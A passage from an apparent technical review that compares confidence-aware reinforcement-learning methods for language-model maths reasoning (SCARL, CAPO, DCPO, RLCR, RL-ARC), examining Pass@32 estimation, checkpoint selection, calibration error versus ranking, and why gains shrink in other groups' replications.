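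The ranking of the confidence-aware methods is less informative because they start from different algorithms. Entropy Advantage Shaping modifies GRPO and SEED-GRPO modifies Dr. GRPO, while SCARL modifies DAPO, which scored highest among the standard algorithms on the larger model. When Ke and colleagues added SCARL to GRPO instead, the combination scored 67.3 on that model, almost the same as SEED-GRPO. They describe the comparison as compute-matched, but DAPO's dynamic sampling can require more generation at each step. The fairest comparison is between DAPO with and without SCARL.

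Most of SCARL's 2.4-point gain over DAPO on the larger model comes from a few problems. Pass@32 rose by 4.9 points on AMC 2023, 2.9 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025. These three sets contain 100 problems in total, so the gains amount to about four more problems solved. Pass@32 fell by 1.0 point on Minerva and rose by 0.1 on MATH-500.

Comparing SEED-GRPO with Dr. GRPO gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary by chance. With the setting used here, SEED-GRPO reduces an advantage by at most 2%, so it should behave almost exactly like Dr. GRPO. On the larger model their averages differ by only 0.1, but on AIME 2025 SEED-GRPO scored 48.0 and Dr. GRPO 43.3. That 4.7-point gap is nearly as large as SCARL's gain on the same benchmark, though the two runs may have differed in other ways.

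Ke and colleagues argue that because SCARL improved both accuracy per attempt and Pass@32, the model must be solving more problems. Their way of estimating Pass@32 weakens this argument. They generate 32 responses to each problem, then repeatedly draw 32 of these at random, with replacement, and count how often a draw contains a correct one. On average, a problem with c correct responses scores

1 − (1 − c/32)³²

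Pass@32 is 0.64 for a problem with one correct response and 0.99 for a problem with four. Going from one correct response to four on three AIME problems would therefore raise the overall Pass@32 by 3.5 points, although the model had already solved all three.

Reporting each run at its best checkpoint also introduces error, because it favours runs whose scores fluctuate more. The best of ten independent scores is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. If two methods perform equally well but their scores have standard deviations of 1 point and half a point, the first will appear about 0.8 points better. SCARL's lead over the final ten checkpoints is more convincing. It was 1.6 points ahead of the next-best method on Pass@32 and 1.1 points ahead on accuracy per attempt. Repeated training runs would still be needed to show how much of that lead is luck.

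Other methods show a sharper trade-off between overall accuracy and accuracy on their most confident answers. Wang and colleagues included SimKO, which aims to improve Pass@k, in their tests of CAPO on Qwen2.5-Math models. SimKO was about 12 points less accurate than GRPO on AMC 2023 and 7.7 points less accurate on AIME 2024, but a high share of its answers were right when it answered only the questions on which it was most confident. A user might therefore prefer SimKO to GRPO for getting a few reliable answers, but not for answering every question.

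Wang and colleagues also tested accuracy and ranking together, by using the model's confidence to help choose among several sampled answers. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the accuracies were:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.3% | 33.3% |
| GSPO | 20.0% | 32.2% |
| CoDaPO | 21.7% | 31.7% |
| CDE | 16.7% | 31.7% |
| SimKO | 11.7% | 23.3% |
| CAPO | 25.3% | 38.3% |

CDE adds a bonus for responses that are less predictable to the model, and CoDaPO weights the advantage by confidence and difficulty. CAPO's five-point lead over GRPO is encouraging because it occurs in both models and is consistent with the better ranking CAPO is designed to produce. On AIME 2025, the larger model's AUROC was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. However, five points on these benchmarks is only three problems out of 60.

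### Calibration and ranking

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, RLCR, C2GSPG and DCPO. They also trained a separate classifier to judge the GRPO model's answers. These are averages over five maths benchmarks and three programming benchmarks:

| | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Code accuracy | Code ECE | Code AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.4% | 0.263 | 51.4% | 0.287 | 0.767 |
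| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | | | |
| GRPO with classifier | 60.4% | 0.271 | 51.4% | 0.320 | 0.765 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 48.2% | 0.186 | 0.840 |
| C2GSPG | 57.6% | 0.230 | | | |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 51.5% | 0.175 | 0.852 |

(On maths, the first row and C2GSPG use token probabilities, while RLCR and DCPO use stated confidence.)

The paper's headline result is a fall in ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and a rise in accuracy of 11.8 points. Both figures compare DCPO with the untrained model, but the ECE baseline comes from the test of that model's stated confidence, and the accuracy baseline comes from the test that used token probabilities.

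DCPO's ECE is only slightly lower than RLCR's, at 0.128 compared with 0.139. Its advantages are larger in accuracy, where it is 4.3 points ahead of RLCR and 3.2 ahead of C2GSPG, and in ranking. On AIME 2025, for example, DCPO had an AUROC of 0.951 and RLCR had 0.621.

DCPO had higher accuracy and lower ECE than RLCR on both code and maths. On code, its accuracy was 3.3 points higher and its ECE was 0.011 lower. On maths, its accuracy was 4.7 points higher for Qwen3-14B and 3.5 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its ECE was 0.005 and 0.020 lower, respectively. Unless they specified otherwise, Ma and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 120 for every method, which avoids choosing the one with the most favourable results.

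The size of the advantage is less certain. On MATH-500, the largest of the maths sets, DCPO and RLCR both scored 90.2%. About 60% of the gap in average accuracy comes from the two AIME sets. The gap on AIME 2024 was 8.8 points, but with four attempts at each of 30 problems, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of up to 4.5 points. Repeating the evaluation reduces this sampling error, but not the variation between training runs.

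The classifier was a weak example of calibrating a model after training, though Ma and colleagues conclude from its poor results that this approach is not enough. Its only inputs were the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and it was trained to predict the group's success rate, so right and wrong answers to the same problem had the same target. Its AUROC on maths was 0.575. In other tests with Qwen3-8B on maths, Lee and Lee's separate estimator reached 0.83, and the CoCal network of Ni and colleagues reached 0.896.

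Lee and Lee also tested whether calibration carries over to other subjects. In RL-ARC, the model states one confidence in its answer, a, and another in its reasoning, r. Training subtracts a second penalty from RLCR's reward:

extra penalty if right = 0.4 · (a − r)²
extra penalty if wrong = 0.15 · r²

The penalties discourage high confidence in an answer when confidence in its reasoning is low, and high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. They also make the reward favour slight underconfidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when answer confidence (a) is about 0.57 and reasoning confidence (r) is about 0.46.

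The RL-ARC evaluation used Qwen3-8B, trained on maths and then tested on six maths benchmarks and six covering other reasoning and factual questions. It compared RL-ARC with RLCR and with Behavioral Calibration, which combines the confidences the model states throughout its reasoning.

| | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
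| Untrained | 55.6% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| With separate estimator | 66.6% | 0.83 | 0.20 | 47.2% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Behavioral Calibration | 66.0% | 0.71 | 0.17 | 51.4% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

Training on correctness alone lowered accuracy on the other subjects by about four points, while RLCR and RL-ARC left it almost unchanged. The effect of a calibration reward on accuracy can therefore depend on the test. RLCR was slightly less accurate than correctness-only training on maths but nearly four points more accurate on those other subjects. The separate estimator ranked answers as well as RL-ARC did on maths, but its AUROC fell to 0.57 on subjects outside its training data.

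Much of the improvement in ECE probably comes from lower confidence overall, not from recognising particular mistakes. Lee and Lee tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by shuffling RL-ARC's confidences among its answers, which keeps the same set of values but breaks their link to individual answers. On maths, ECE was 0.40 with correctness-only training, 0.19 with the shuffled confidences and 0.18 with the real ones. On the other subjects, the figures were 0.50, 0.19 and 0.16. Lee and Lee rightly conclude that a flatter spread of confidences can't explain the whole gain, but the shuffled values still achieve more than 90% of it.

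ECE needs a ranking measure beside it because a model can have a low ECE on a benchmark while its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance. On Big-Math, the source of the training problems, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with Behavioral Calibration had an ECE of 0.03 but an AUROC of 0.50.

RLCR had the same ECE of 0.03 on Big-Math, where it was right 66% of the time. On GSM8K, an easier set where it was right 90% of the time, its ECE was 0.24. A model that stated a confidence of about 0.66 on every problem would have nearly the same ECE on each set. Correctness-only training had a lower ECE on GSM8K, at 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.48, compared with 0.64 for RLCR.

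### Results from other groups

In these comparisons, the best overall results usually belong to the method that the paper introduces. Several methods have done worse when another group tested them. The table gives their accuracy on maths compared with training on correctness alone, in percentage points:

| | In the method's own paper | In other groups' tests |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | −0.2 | −0.6 to −7.4 |
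| C2GSPG | +0.6 to +1.8 | −2.8 |
| DCPO | +0.4 | −5.0 |

Ma and colleagues tested RLCR and C2GSPG, Lee and Lee also tested RLCR, and Ni and colleagues tested DCPO. RLCR's largest drop in accuracy was from 59.5% to 52.1%, on a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

*CoDaPO* (2025) reports in its abstract higher reasoning accuracy than existing reinforcement learning methods. But when Wang and colleagues used confidence to choose among CoDaPO's answers, it solved about one more problem out of 60 than GRPO on the smaller model and about one fewer on the larger.

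This pattern has several possible causes. Researchers usually spend more time tuning their own method than its competitors, and a method that happens to do well in its first tests is more likely to be published. The later tests also used different models, training problems and prompts, and they may underestimate the effect because the groups running them were promoting their own methods. The real effect on accuracy is probably between the values in the two columns.

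Part of a loss in accuracy may come from asking the model to state its confidence, as in Ni and colleagues' test of DCPO. In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR was 3.9 points less accurate than plain GRPO, but the gap was only 0.9 points when the GRPO model also had to state its confidence. Papers should report both figures, because the first measures the accuracy lost by a user who doesn't need a stated confidence, while the second comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward.

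Changing a method's settings can also affect accuracy as much as changing the method. Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL-ARC using six settings for the two extra penalties. Maths accuracy ranged from 54.1% to 57.6%, with no clear relation to the strength of the penalties. RL-ARC scored 56.5% with its default settings and RLCR scored 54.8%, so RL-ARC's reported advantage is smaller than the variation between its settings. Training each version five times, as Xu and colleagues did for ACE, would make such differences easier to interpret.

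Even reliable results from these papers might not extend to larger models or other kinds of work. Most of the tests use Qwen models, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. Maths is the main training subject in all four papers, and most of the benchmarks have short answers that a program can check. The training runs also capped responses at 3,000 to 4,096 tokens. A response that is cut off before giving an answer normally counts as wrong, so these experiments partly reward brevity on hard problems. Brevity can also affect any measure of confidence that depends on length.

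None of these experiments involves a frontier model. The leading developers may say in their technical reports and system cards whether they use confidence-aware rewards, but those documents were not checked for this comparison.
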